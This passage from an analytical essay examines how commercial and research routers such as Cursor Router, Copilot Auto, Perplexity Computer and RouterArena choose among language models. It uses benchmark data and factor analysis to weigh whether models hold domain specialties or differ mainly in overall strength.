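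In April 2026, according to GitHub, Copilot's pool included the specialist programming models GPT-5.3-Codex and Grok Code Fast 1, alongside general models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. By June, the examples in GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) were two Claude models and two versions of GPT-5.4, all of them general. Even in April, the router wasn't separating code from other subjects, because nearly everything Copilot does is code and GitHub had already matched the models to that subject when it chose the pool.

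Switching models mid-conversation also adds cost, because providers can reuse their stored processing of earlier text only if the same model responds. GitHub found that switching in the middle of a session raised costs without improving quality much, so Auto picks a model at the first message and reconsiders only after Copilot has condensed the conversation. In a long coding session, each handover means paying for a new model to read the conversation, so a specialist's advantage has to exceed that cost, even if coordination uses only a small part of what each specialist knows, as Drexler expected.

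Cursor's router, launched in July 2026, is the best evidence for task specialties among the coding tools. O'Keefe and Volkov describe its four steps in *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*.

1. A predictor named Compass gives each turn of the conversation a complexity score between 0 and 1. Its developers trained it on what users did next. Moving on to another task counted as success, and correcting the software counted as failure.
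2. If the turn looks simple enough, it goes to Grok, a cheap model.
3. Otherwise, the router classifies the turn by domain (such as databases or user interfaces), by task (such as fixing bugs or writing tests), and by features such as whether the change is visual.
4. It then chooses among frontier models that have done clearly better than the cheap model on that kind of work, while keeping the average cost within a budget.

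The first two steps separate price tiers, and the last two look for models' strengths. O'Keefe and Volkov say no model is best at every kind of work. OpenAI's Sol did well at planning and understanding existing code, Anthropic's Opus at databases and running software systems, and Anthropic's more expensive Fable at debugging and visual work. If these are differences in quality, the ranking of general models changes with the task.

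Some of these differences may be in price, however. O'Keefe and Volkov attribute Grok's strength in routine work to its low cost, and they also praise Sol for costing less than other frontier models. They consider Fable most useful where its better results justify its higher cost. Under a fixed budget, comparative advantage could produce the same assignments even if Fable were best at everything.

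A frontier model qualifies for a category if Cursor is about 75% confident that it beats the cheap model there. This rule compares price tiers, so it doesn't show that one frontier model beats another. A model exactly as good as the cheap one would also pass in about a quarter of categories by luck. Cursor did test the finished router on new data and then on live traffic. O'Keefe and Volkov report that its most capable mode satisfied users slightly more than Fable did at 68% lower cost. That result is for the whole router, so it doesn't show how much came from moving easy work to Grok and how much from matching models to kinds of work.

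On a help page from September 2026, Cursor describes its goal more plainly as finding the cheapest model that still produces comparable results. It requires customers to keep Grok 4.5 available because the router can't save money without a cheap and capable model. The strengths are all within programming, a narrow range compared with Drexler's chemists and financial managers.

### Routers that identify the kind of task

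A router can take the type of task into account without choosing between specialist models. LiteLLM, a program that gives developers one connection to many models, can infer the phase of a coding agent's work from the tools the agent uses. It assigns each phase to a tier and gives each tier a model. It waits until a new phase has lasted for two consecutive calls before responding to it, because an agent in the middle of editing may briefly open a file to check something. In a related LiteLLM setup, simple requests go to Claude Haiku, medium ones to Sonnet, and complex ones to Opus.

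The open-source vLLM Semantic Router comes closer to routing by specialty. According to Lu and colleagues, it classifies each request into one of several preset categories and picks the model with the highest score for that category. This is the calculation behind *D*, the accuracy from using the best model in each domain. The operator chooses which models are in the pool. Lu and colleagues used open models of various sizes and some proprietary ones, so in their test a router designed to choose by subject was choosing among models from different tiers.

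Perplexity, a search company that builds on other companies' models, makes the boldest claim about specialization. Its product Computer, released in February 2026, divides a job into parts and sends each part to whichever of 19 models does it best, Fortune (2026) reported. Data Phoenix lists six of the assignments:

- Claude Opus 4.6 does the core reasoning.
- Gemini does research.
- ChatGPT 5.2 recalls information from long texts.
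- Grok does lightweight tasks.
- Nano Banana makes images.
- Veo 3.1 makes video.

The last two, an image generator and a video generator, are specialists because they produce things a text model can't. They fit Drexler's prediction well, since he included the kind of output among the features that distinguish services, but a buyer who needs a video has no general text model to compare with Veo. The other four are general models. Grok's assignment is effectively a price tier, and Perplexity considers the other three better at different kinds of text work.

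Perplexity also published usage figures. According to VentureBeat, two models handled more than 90% of its business customers' tasks in January 2025, but by December no model handled more than 25%. Executives attributed the change partly to Perplexity's better routing and partly to models "getting better at different things". The routing explanation weakens the figures as evidence that models are specializing. If Perplexity's router spreads work over more models, the shares partly measure what Perplexity believes about those models.

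The number of models also grew. Perplexity counted a new frontier model every 17.5 days in 2025. Each model's share tends to fall when there are more to choose from, even if they are all good at the same things.

Users' choices by subject are more useful evidence. In December 2025, Perplexity's users preferred Gemini Flash for visual output and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for coding, and used GPT-5.1 most for medical research. If subscribers paid the same whichever model they picked, their choices resemble the comparison at equal prices and count in favor of specialties. But people may choose a model for its reputation rather than its accuracy, and GPT-5.1 is a general model.

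A Perplexity executive summarized the company's position as models specializing, not commoditizing, according to *Perplexity’s new Computer is another bet that users need many AI models*. But whether models specialize and whether they become commodities are separate questions, because models sold in price tiers needn't be commodities either. Perplexity also has a commercial interest in the claim, since it sells access to many models and does better if customers need more than one.

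### What RouterArena measured

Companies that sell routers usually publish their own measurements. RouterArena, an independent comparison by Lu and colleagues at Rice University, tested twelve routers on about 8,400 questions. The questions cover nine domains and 44 categories, based on the Dewey Decimal library classification with religion left out. The researchers also gave every question to 42 models. They classed a question as easy if at least 20 models got it right and as hard if no more than four did.

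The results for four routers in use outside research were as follows. Costs are for a thousand questions.

| Router | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard | Cost, all questions | Cost, easy | Cost, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 95.1% | 27.5% | $14.02 | $5.68 | $35.73 |
| Microsoft | 68.1% | 93.3% | 17.9% | $0.54 | $0.30 | $1.05 |
| Not Diamond | 68.0% | 92.5% | 15.1% | $9.34 | $6.34 | $15.16 |
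| vLLM Semantic Router | 67.3% | 95.3% | 8.7% | $1.67 | $1.56 | $1.87 |

The GPT-5 row probably doesn't describe ChatGPT's router, so it is safer to treat it as one strong model. Lu and colleagues also tested the single model gpt-5, which scored 74.04%, almost exactly the same as this row. The row's average price was a round $10.00 per million output tokens, which would be an odd coincidence for a mixture of models at different prices.

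On that reading, Microsoft's router was six points less accurate than gpt-5 and cost about a twenty-sixth as much. On easy questions, the accuracy gap was less than two points. This is what a good tiered router should do, though much of the saving may come from having many cheap models in the pool rather than from how well the router chooses among them.

The costs also give some indication of what each router responds to. Microsoft's router spent three and a half times as much on hard questions as on easy ones, while vLLM's spent only 1.2 times as much. This fits their descriptions, since Microsoft's router estimates difficulty and vLLM's identifies the subject. But the evidence is only suggestive, since gpt-5 also cost six times as much on hard questions without any apparent routing. It probably reasons longer on them.

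The vLLM router's choices were also unstable. Lu and colleagues rewrote 420 questions with different wording, grammar or spelling, none of which should change the subject, and the router picked the same model only 35% of the time. A router that can't reliably recognize a subject won't benefit much from having specialists in its pool. It did save about 35% compared with its best single model, while losing less than two points of accuracy, but this is the kind of gain that price tiers produce.

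In this test, the router from the company Not Diamond chose from 26 models and gave the weakest evidence of specialties. It was 87% as accurate as the best model in its pool and cost 71% more, so a buyer would have done better to use that model for everything. A large pool therefore doesn't guarantee a gain over *B*, the accuracy of the best single model, though a better router might have found a gain with the same pool.

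RouterArena covers a broad range of subjects, but it can't settle the question of specialties. Lu and colleagues break down each router's accuracy by difficulty, not by domain, so readers can't calculate the domain gain from their results. Their definition of difficulty can also hide specialties, because a question that only four of 42 models answer correctly counts as hard whether those four are the strongest models or four that do well on an unusual subject.

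Four of the seven research pools listed contain at least one model made for code, mathematics or Chinese, such as CodeLlama or a mathematical version of Qwen. Microsoft's current commercial pool is much larger but has none. Researchers can easily add a specialist to an experiment, while a company has to host it, test it and replace it when it becomes outdated.

### How many routers are tiered

The classification below covers ten products. The dates refer to the documentation or reports behind each description.

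| Router | Pool | Signal | What it optimizes | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 (August to December 2025) | OpenAI's fast and reasoning models | Complexity | Quality, speed and cost | Tiers |
| Amazon Bedrock (August 2026) | Two models from one family | Predicted quality of responses | Quality and cost | Tiers |
| Microsoft model router (June to November 2026) | 43 general models | Type and difficulty of request | Quality and cost, by mode | Tiers |
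| GitHub Copilot Auto (April to June 2026) | General and coding models | Availability and complexity | Quality, cost and reliability | Tiers |
| LiteLLM complexity router (2026) | Models that the operator assigns to tiers | Complexity or phase of work | Quality and cost | Tiers |
| Cursor Router (July to September 2026) | A cheap model and several frontier models | Complexity, then kind of coding work | User satisfaction within a budget | Mixed |
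| vLLM Semantic Router (2025) | Chosen by the operator | Subject category | Highest score in the category | Mixed |
| Perplexity Computer (February 2026) | 19 models, including image and video generators | Kind of task | Best model for each part | Mixed |
| OpenRouter Auto (mid-2026) | Models from many developers | Content of the prompt | "Best" model | Unclear |
| Replit Auto (2026) | Not specified | Task | Quality and cost | Unclear |

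Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the model marketplace OpenRouter uses Not Diamond's technology to choose models. OpenRouter may therefore look for differences between models of similar price, but a prompt's content can indicate its difficulty as easily as its subject. The company behind Replit, a tool for building software, says only that its router selects an appropriate model while balancing quality and cost.

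Five of the ten routers are tiered, three are mixed and two are unclear. Tiered routers are therefore a majority only among the eight that can be classified, by five to three. HuggingChat Omni matches requests to descriptions of task types, and NVIDIA's router blueprint comes in a task version as well as a complexity version. If both also counted as mixed, five of ten classified routers would be tiered, which is no longer a majority.

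Gergely's own mid-2026 list points more to price tiers than to task specialties. Apart from Copilot and Cursor, he names eleven products, six from routing vendors and five gateways with routing built in. He describes five of the eleven in terms of savings, price or difficulty, and none as sending requests to models made for a particular subject. But he was looking for ways to cut engineering departments' AI spending, so he was more likely to find products that advertise savings.

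Counting users gives a more lopsided result. ChatGPT's router was tiered, and it served hundreds of millions of people before OpenAI withdrew it from free users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. For several months in 2025, most people whose questions went through a router were probably using ChatGPT's.

The evidence that routers choose among general models is stronger than the evidence that they choose only by tier. Apart from Copilot's coding models and Perplexity's image and video generators, every model these companies name for a task is a general one. Even the mixed routers choose by relative strength among models that can all do the work.

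Routers that companies build for themselves could change this conclusion, but there is no known census of them. A company that has trained its own model for insurance claims may send claims to it with a single line of code. That would clearly be routing to a specialist, but it would not appear in any vendor's documentation.

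## Whether models differ by domain or only in overall strength

If general models differed only in overall strength, no router could find task specialties among them. Psychologists have studied a similar question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Their main tool is factor analysis, which they use to look for a few hidden quantities that could explain many test scores. Researchers now apply it to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests.

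### Level and profile

Take four invented models and their scores, in percent, on four benchmarks.

| Model | Law | Medicine | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 35 |
| Q | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 55 |
| R | 84 | 74 | 56 | 46 | 65 |
| S | 76 | 66 | 64 | 54 | 65 |

The average scores are 70 in law, 60 in medicine, 50 in code and 40 in mathematics. P is 20 points below average on every benchmark and Q is exactly average, so a single number describes each of them. R and S are both 10 points above average overall. But R is 14 points above in law and medicine and only 6 in code and mathematics, while S has the opposite pattern. Factor analysis splits each score accordingly:

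$$x_{mj}=\mu_j+\lambda_j\,g_m+e_{mj}$$

Here *x* is the score of model *m* on benchmark *j*, μ is the benchmark's average, and *g* is the model's overall level. The coefficient λ, which is 1 throughout this example, is how strongly the benchmark's scores depend on that level. The remainder, *e*, is zero for P and Q and either +4 or −4 for R and S. Remainders form a profile of strengths if they keep the same sign across related benchmarks, but are noise if they are random.

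A model's overall level explains 95% of the variance in this table (the squared distances between scores and benchmark averages). But R beats S by 8 points in law and trails it by 8 points in code. Choosing a model by domain gives an average of 69%, which is 4 points more than the best single model's 65%. Level explains so much of the variance mainly because P scores low in every domain. The gain from choosing by domain is still 4 points without P, and also with only R and S, but the share of variance that level explains falls to 68% in the first case and to zero in the second. Psychologists call this effect range restriction, meaning that tests look less related in a sample of similar people than in the wider population.

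Researchers also report the share in two ways. Principal component analysis divides up all the variance, including each benchmark's noise and quirks, while factor analysis divides up only the variance the benchmarks have in common. A 75% share therefore means different things under the two methods.

### How large the general factor is

In the first study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and identified three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. The largest factor accounted for 33% of the common variance. All three are general skills, so this result doesn't show that one model is better at law and another at medicine.

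Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that a few dimensions were enough to describe the capabilities of about 100 public models, and that model families differed only in how efficiently they turned computing power into capability. They could also use GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict how well it would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent.

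Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a single general factor among 591 models on twelve tests. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to a lack of diversity in the tests. Zhu (2026) points out in *One Capability or Many?* that the rule for deciding how many factors to keep also matters, and cites a study that kept eight.

Work from 2026 mostly finds that one dimension accounts for much of the difference in models' scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu both use scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, studies models released between 2019 and 2025. The research institute Epoch AI reports that the main dimension explains a smaller share of the variation in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis of benchmarks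 created since 2023.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | 33% of common variance |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Created since 2023 | About half of total variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% of total variance |

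In Zhu's study, a configuration is a model with a particular setting for reasoning length, so the same model can appear more than once. Zhu kept only dimensions larger than those that random data of the same size would produce. The second dimension measured 0.91, below the 1.57 cutoff, so only the first remained.

Zhu also ran a prediction test, which can detect smaller differences. Four of the twelve benchmarks measure paid professional work or multi-step work with tools. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A single average per model explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. Three factors also predicted better than the average on most of the other benchmarks, but the advantage reversed under tree-based prediction methods, which fitted the data worse. Models differ somewhat in ways beyond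 overall strength, but accounting for those differences improves predictions only a little.

### Old models, small models and close rivals

Most of these samples mix models that a buyer would never compare. A model from several years ago is usually worse than a current one at both chemistry and programming, which makes the two subjects look closely related. In Zhu's sample, release date alone explained about half the variation in the general factor.

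Removing the effect of date lowered the general factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) made a similar correction for model size on another leaderboard, which lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. The general factor remained after both corrections but was smaller than the raw scores suggested.

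When models are close in overall strength, the remaining differences in their scores may be mostly noise, so a weak general factor among flagships doesn't prove that they have specialties. A real specialty should appear on several benchmarks in the same domain and persist from one release to the next.

In Epoch AI's comparison of 15 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, where 1 means both benchmarks rank the models identically. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, two models would swap places about 20% of the time between tests in the same category and 25% of the time between tests in different categories. By this rough estimate, most rank reversals between categories would happen even without a change of subject. But the estimate covers all pairs of models, and swaps should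 be more common among models of similar strength. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks spanning long periods have higher correlations.

### The Claude dimension

The second dimension in Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark scores is the best candidate for a lasting profile of strengths and weaknesses. Models with high values on it did relatively well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively poorly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The dimension was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had to estimate missing scores from similar models.

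Later evidence partly supports this profile. In *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Epoch AI compared Claude models' results in each domain with their own overall level. Their relative strength in software engineering lasted through most generations. Their relative weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their overall level in that domain.

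Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but scores rise together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in either world. Anthropic's emphasis on agentic coding did not also make Claude exceptional at mathematics, which is weak evidence for the contingent world. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is further evidence for it, unless training for one industry also helps in others.

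The contingent world fits Drexler's premise that bodies of knowledge are only loosely connected, but it doesn't lead to his collection of specialized services if one company can afford to train all the abilities into one model. A large general factor suggests that current general models differ mainly in overall strength, and it therefore doesn't refute his argument about learning.

### When models make the same mistakes

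Two models with the same overall strength may still fail on different questions, which raises *O*, the accuracy of an outcome oracle. Factor studies of benchmark averages can't detect this because they don't compare answers to individual questions.

One measure of how similar two models are is how often they choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On questions with four options, random errors would match a third of the time, so a higher rate suggests a common cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) studied such errors in a large set of models, including many from Hugging Face. At least five of those are variants of the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Models with a common ancestor share much of their training and may also share its gaps, so a pool of variants offers less variety than the same number of unrelated models.

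Current flagships also fail at some of the same difficult work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Failures that every model shares do not increase *O*, although models may fail the same task for different reasons.

### Two flagships in September 2026

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026, were close in overall strength but ranked differently in software and mathematics. In *AI in math*, Epoch AI gives Astra 166 and Fable 164 on its index of general capability. Fable led by 167 to 164 on the software version of the index, while Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version. Claude's earlier profile would suggest this difference.

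OpenAI's launch table, in *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a different result for software. Astra scores higher than Fable 5.1 on all five coding tests that include both models, including 74.1% against 67.4% on DeepSWE. However, OpenAI chose which tests to list, and on two of them it gave Astra extra instructions about writing clean code. The two sources' results match for mathematics but not for software, so choosing a different set of tests can remove the reversal.

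The lead also reverses between two academic tests in the launch table. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult exam covering many academic subjects, Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with tools and Astra 57.2%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Astra scored 97.6% and Fable 87.8%. Fable's higher total on Humanity's Last Exam doesn't show which subjects it is better at. OpenAI explains how it obtained several other Claude scores but gives no such details for this exam, so differences in tools or settings could account for some of Fable's lead.

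Epoch AI's test on open problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős was more controlled. According to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model had one attempt at each of 68 problems, with the same tools, no internet access, 72 hours of working time and a budget of $300. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved two problems, and Fable 5.1 and three other models solved none.

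If Astra and Fable were equally able and produced only two solutions between them, both would be Astra's a quarter of the time by chance. Repeated attempts make luck a less likely explanation. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports that Astra solved one of the problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, counting the original run, though some attempts used different budgets or set-ups. Fable had only one attempt at each problem, so its chance of success remains uncertain.

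Different tools can't explain the Erdős result, but the domain may not fully explain it either. A model might find a correct argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean, so the score depends on formal proof-writing and cost as well as mathematics. The budget display also treated the models differently, because Epoch AI's software charged Astra at an older model's prices and overstated how much money it had left. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and excluded a third solution that had cost $405, but Astra might have worked differently if it had been shown its true budget.

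Together, the results on FrontierMath and the Erdős problems are evidence that Astra really does lead in mathematics. Fable's lead on Humanity's Last Exam is weaker evidence of a specialty because the exam mixes subjects and the settings are unclear. The only other capability measure in OpenAI's table on which Fable 5.1 beats Astra is Artificial Analysis's composite index, by 65.7 to 61.2. But Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Astra leads on three individual tests, including Terminal-Bench v4.0, a test of command-line tasks.

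The leading company in mathematics had also changed within months. Before Astra came out, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported scores of 88% for Anthropic's model and about 75% for OpenAI's. A router that kept sending mathematics to one company without rechecking would soon have been using the weaker model. Lasting differences between companies are harder to establish than differences between two releases.

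Differences in test settings are still a problem when comparing newer models. In November, OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work and claimed a 5.5-point lead for Astra. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the models used different reasoning settings and that Astra's score covered 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113. The lead may partly reflect these differences.

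Some differences between models in a domain come from refusal policies. OpenAI left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry comparisons because the models refused most of the questions. A laboratory that needs answers would have reason to send those questions to another model, even if Fable knows as much chemistry. From the laboratory's point of view, the other model has a task specialty, but Anthropic could remove that advantage by changing what Fable refuses.

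### What text benchmarks leave out

The general factor describes only the models and tasks in the sample. Zhu excluded the one benchmark that used images as well as text, because requiring scores on it would have reduced the sample from 96 configurations to 66 at most. Including only models with scores on nearly every test also favors general-purpose models.

Speech recognizers and systems that predict protein shapes have no scores on law exams, so such a sample would exclude them before the analysis began. Epoch AI mentions AlphaGo, which played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. If half the models in a sample were like AlphaGo, each built for a different game, and the tests included those games, a single number for each model would predict very little about its scores.

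## How much accuracy is gained by choosing a model by domain

Anyone with results for every model in a pool on the same questions can calculate the domain gain directly. *LLMRouterBench* (January 2026) has such results for a pool of 20 small models on 15 datasets and a pool of 13 flagship models on ten.

The small models all have seven to nine billion parameters, so they cost roughly the same to run. The developers chose similar sizes to test whether comparable models have complementary strengths, since a pool of mixed sizes would mostly have shown that larger models do better. Any accuracy gained by choosing among the small models by domain is therefore hard to attribute to differences in price tier. The flagship models date from 2025 and cost between $0.54 and $15 per million output tokens.

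### Twenty models of similar size

The 15 datasets cover mathematics, code, logic, knowledge and emotion recognition in dialogue. The developers trained each router on a random 70% of the questions, scored it on the other 30%, and repeated this with five different splits. Shihab and colleagues quote the resulting averages, which match those in the benchmark's appendix.

| How the model is chosen | Average accuracy |
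|---|---|
| At random | 48.79% |
| Best single model (Qwen3-8B) | 68.01% |
| Best router (Avengers) | 71.94% |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.10% |
| Outcome oracle | 91.64% |

With datasets as the domains, the last two rows are *D* and *O*, and the best single model gives *B*:

$$D-B=73.10-68.01=5.09\qquad O-D=91.64-73.10=18.54$$

Choosing a model by dataset gains about 5 points of accuracy, which is 22% of what an oracle gains by choosing the best model for each question. The remaining 18.54 points come from different models answering different questions correctly within the same dataset.

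The 5-point gain among models of the same size is what the specialty reading predicts. Some of it could be luck, because the developers picked the best model for each dataset using the same questions they scored it on. The routers provide a check because they were trained on separate questions. Avengers sorts its training questions into 64 clusters by similarity and records how well each model did in each. It then sends a new question to a model that did well on similar ones. This gained 3.93 points over Qwen3-8B, about three-quarters of the gain from choosing by domain, so most of that gain is probably real.

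Avengers relies on coarse differences between questions. It represents questions with a text encoder of seven billion parameters, and replacing that with one of 23 million lowered its accuracy by less than a point. The developers suggest that much of what routers gain may come from telling apart broad kinds of question, such as mathematics and code. RouterDC, which works much like Drexler's matching scheme, averaged 61.33%, worse than using Qwen3-8B for everything.

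The appendix also lists each model's scores on all 11,480 questions. Qwen3-8B averages 69.23% on them, and using the best model for each dataset averages 73.15%, a domain gain of 3.92 points. The gain on the test questions was higher, at 5.09 points, almost entirely because Qwen3-8B did slightly worse on them than on the full set.

### Most of the gain comes from two programming tests

On the full set, Qwen3-8B leads or ties for the lead on four datasets and trails by less than six points on nine others. It trails by 21 points on MBPP and 15 on HumanEval, which both test writing short Python programs. These two datasets account for 62% of the gain from choosing a model by domain.

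A third programming test, LiveCodeBench, uses competition problems and gives a very different ranking.

| Model | MBPP | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.7% | 62.2% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 76.0% | 77.4% | 27.9% |
| Fin-R1 | 69.0% | 77.4% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 25.0% | 64.7% |

A router that sent all code to Qwen2.5-Coder, a model made for programming, would gain accuracy on short programs but lose 40 points on competition problems.

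Most of the 20 models do better on HumanEval than on LiveCodeBench, but the DeepSeek model solves 65% of LiveCodeBench's competition problems and only 25% of HumanEval's short programs. A model that can solve competition problems can presumably write a short function, so it may have lost marks for the format of its answers. If so, a router would still gain accuracy by avoiding the model on HumanEval, but an operator could also gain accuracy by fixing the formatting. That part of the domain gain wouldn't reflect a specialty in any useful sense.

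Fin-R1's results don't match its specialty either. Its developers trained it for financial reasoning, but it ties for first on HumanEval and comes second on MBPP, both coding tests. On FinQA, which asks questions about financial data, it ties for fifth, behind four general models. UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1, comes fifth on the medical exam questions of MedQA. It scores 68.5%, only 0.2 points more than the ordinary Llama 3.1 and 13 points less than the leader.

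These results show that a model's name does not reliably indicate what it does best. They are weaker evidence against specialist training, because most of the general models that outperformed the specialists are newer. UltraMedical dates from 2024 and Qwen3-8B from 2025, so a year of general progress may have outweighed the medical training.

### From datasets to subjects

Datasets differ in format, difficulty and scoring rules as well as domain, and a model can lead on a dataset for any of these reasons. A fairer test picks one model for each of the benchmark's five broad categories, which its developers set without considering which model did best on which dataset.

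Qwen3-8B then leads in mathematics. Other models beat it by 1.9 points in logic, 0.8 in knowledge, 0.7 in recognizing emotions and less than 0.1 in code. With every dataset still weighted equally, the domain gain falls to 0.69 points. The knowledge category includes both medicine and finance, which Drexler would certainly have kept apart, but treating each as its own domain raises the gain only to about 1 point.

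| Domains | Best single model | Best model for each domain | Domain gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 datasets, test questions | 68.01% | 73.10% | 5.09 |
| 15 datasets, all questions | 69.23% | 73.15% | 3.92 |
| 5 categories, all questions | 69.23% | 69.92% | 0.69 |
| 5 categories, without Qwen3-8B | 65.46% | 69.43% | 3.97 |

The result depends heavily on Qwen3-8B. In the last row, which leaves it out, the best single model is NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano, and choosing by category gains almost 4 points, half of them from code. The other 19 models clearly have strengths in different subjects, but Qwen3-8B is close enough to the best in every category that a buyer who has it gains very little from the rest. Qwen3-8B is also about the same size as the models it hides, whereas the dominant model in the invented example cost ten times as much as the two specialists it hid.

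The benchmark behind these figures leaves out specialized professional fields, very long documents and tasks with images, according to its developers. Those are some of the areas where a specialist is most likely to do well, so the gain of less than a point is not a reliable estimate for, say, a law firm or a radiology department.

### Thirteen flagships

GPT-5 is the most accurate flagship, averaging 65.96% on the test questions. It leads on seven of the ten datasets, so the gain from choosing a model by domain comes only from the other three.

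| Dataset | GPT-5 | Best model | Best score | GPT-5's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench (repairing real software) | 16.67% | Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.33% | 18.66 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 48.47% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.51% | 6.04 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 69.90% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.17% | 7.27 |

$$D-B=\frac{18.66+6.04+7.27}{10}=3.20$$

Using the best model for each dataset gives an average accuracy of 69.16%, compared with 85.66% for the outcome oracle. Choosing by domain achieves 16% of the oracle's gain, a smaller share than among the small models.

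Price doesn't explain this gain. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same prices per token, and a pool of only those two still has a domain gain of 3.12 points. This is close to the economists' comparison at equal prices.

However, more than half of the gain comes from SWE-Bench, where GPT-5's score is strangely low. GPT-5 ranks tenth of 13 on SWE-Bench but first on LiveCodeBench, which also tests programming. The low score may reflect how the developers ran the test more than how well GPT-5 repairs software. Without SWE-Bench, the domain gain over the other nine datasets is 1.48 points. Choosing models by the benchmark's categories instead of its datasets gives a gain of 1.70 points, with Gemini 2.5 Pro best at code and at following instructions.

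The best single model also depends on the mix of questions. The averages give AIME, a mathematics contest with 60 questions, the same weight as SimpleQA, which has 4,326. If every question counts equally, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtakes GPT-5 by 59.1% to 58.6%, and the gain from choosing a model by domain is 2.7 points.

Avengers-Pro, a version of Avengers that also considers cost, was the most accurate router on the flagships. Its developers report that it was up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5 in relative terms, which is 2.6 percentage points, or about four-fifths of the domain gain. They also report that it could match GPT-5's accuracy while costing up to 31.7% less.

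The saving seems to come from price tiers, with cheap models answering the questions they can handle, but it also depends on the SWE-Bench results. At a setting that saved about 30%, Avengers-Pro averaged 66.21%, slightly more than GPT-5, and its advantage on SWE-Bench alone added 1.6 points to that average. With GPT-5's score on SWE-Bench, Avengers-Pro would have averaged less than GPT-5 and no longer counted as matching it.

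Several routers didn't manage even this. HybridLLM and FrugalGPT, which chose between GPT-5 and the much cheaper Qwen3-235B, averaged 57.56% and 59.71%. The commercial router OpenRouter did worst compared with GPT-5, at −24.7%. That figure compares OpenRouter's average over nine datasets with GPT-5's over ten, because OpenRouter has no score on the tool-use test. On the same nine datasets, the difference is −24.2%.

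OpenRouter also chose from a different pool of 28 models, which the developers couldn't change. The pool included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but also many smaller and older models. OpenRouter cost about 23% less than GPT-5 on the nine datasets, so it may have been giving up accuracy to save money. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models in the pool had specialties.

### Routers stop at about the same accuracy

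*The Routing Plateau*, published in June 2026, measures how much of the oracle's gain routers miss. It tests 21 routing methods on five benchmarks with pools of 9 to 112 models. The five best methods differ by only 0.22 points on average. Even the best versions fall 10.6 to 29.4 points short of the oracle, depending on the benchmark.

One of the simplest routing methods finds the training questions most similar to a new one and picks the model that did best on them. It ranks among the top three methods on every benchmark, and routers with elaborate training hardly improve on it. This is consistent with Avengers, which used coarse differences between models.

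The routers also make surprisingly different choices, given how similar their scores are. On one benchmark, two of the better routers picked different models for up to 70% of questions. Each succeeded where the other failed about equally often, so their averages stayed close. If some routers had learned to recognize finer specialties that others missed, they should have done better on the questions where their choices differed.

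On four of the five benchmarks, questions that few models can answer make up 8.5% to 16% of the total but account for more than half of the gap to the oracle. Routers choose much the same models for these hard questions as for the rest, and they strongly favor whichever model is best overall. The models that get the hard questions right are spread more evenly across the pool.

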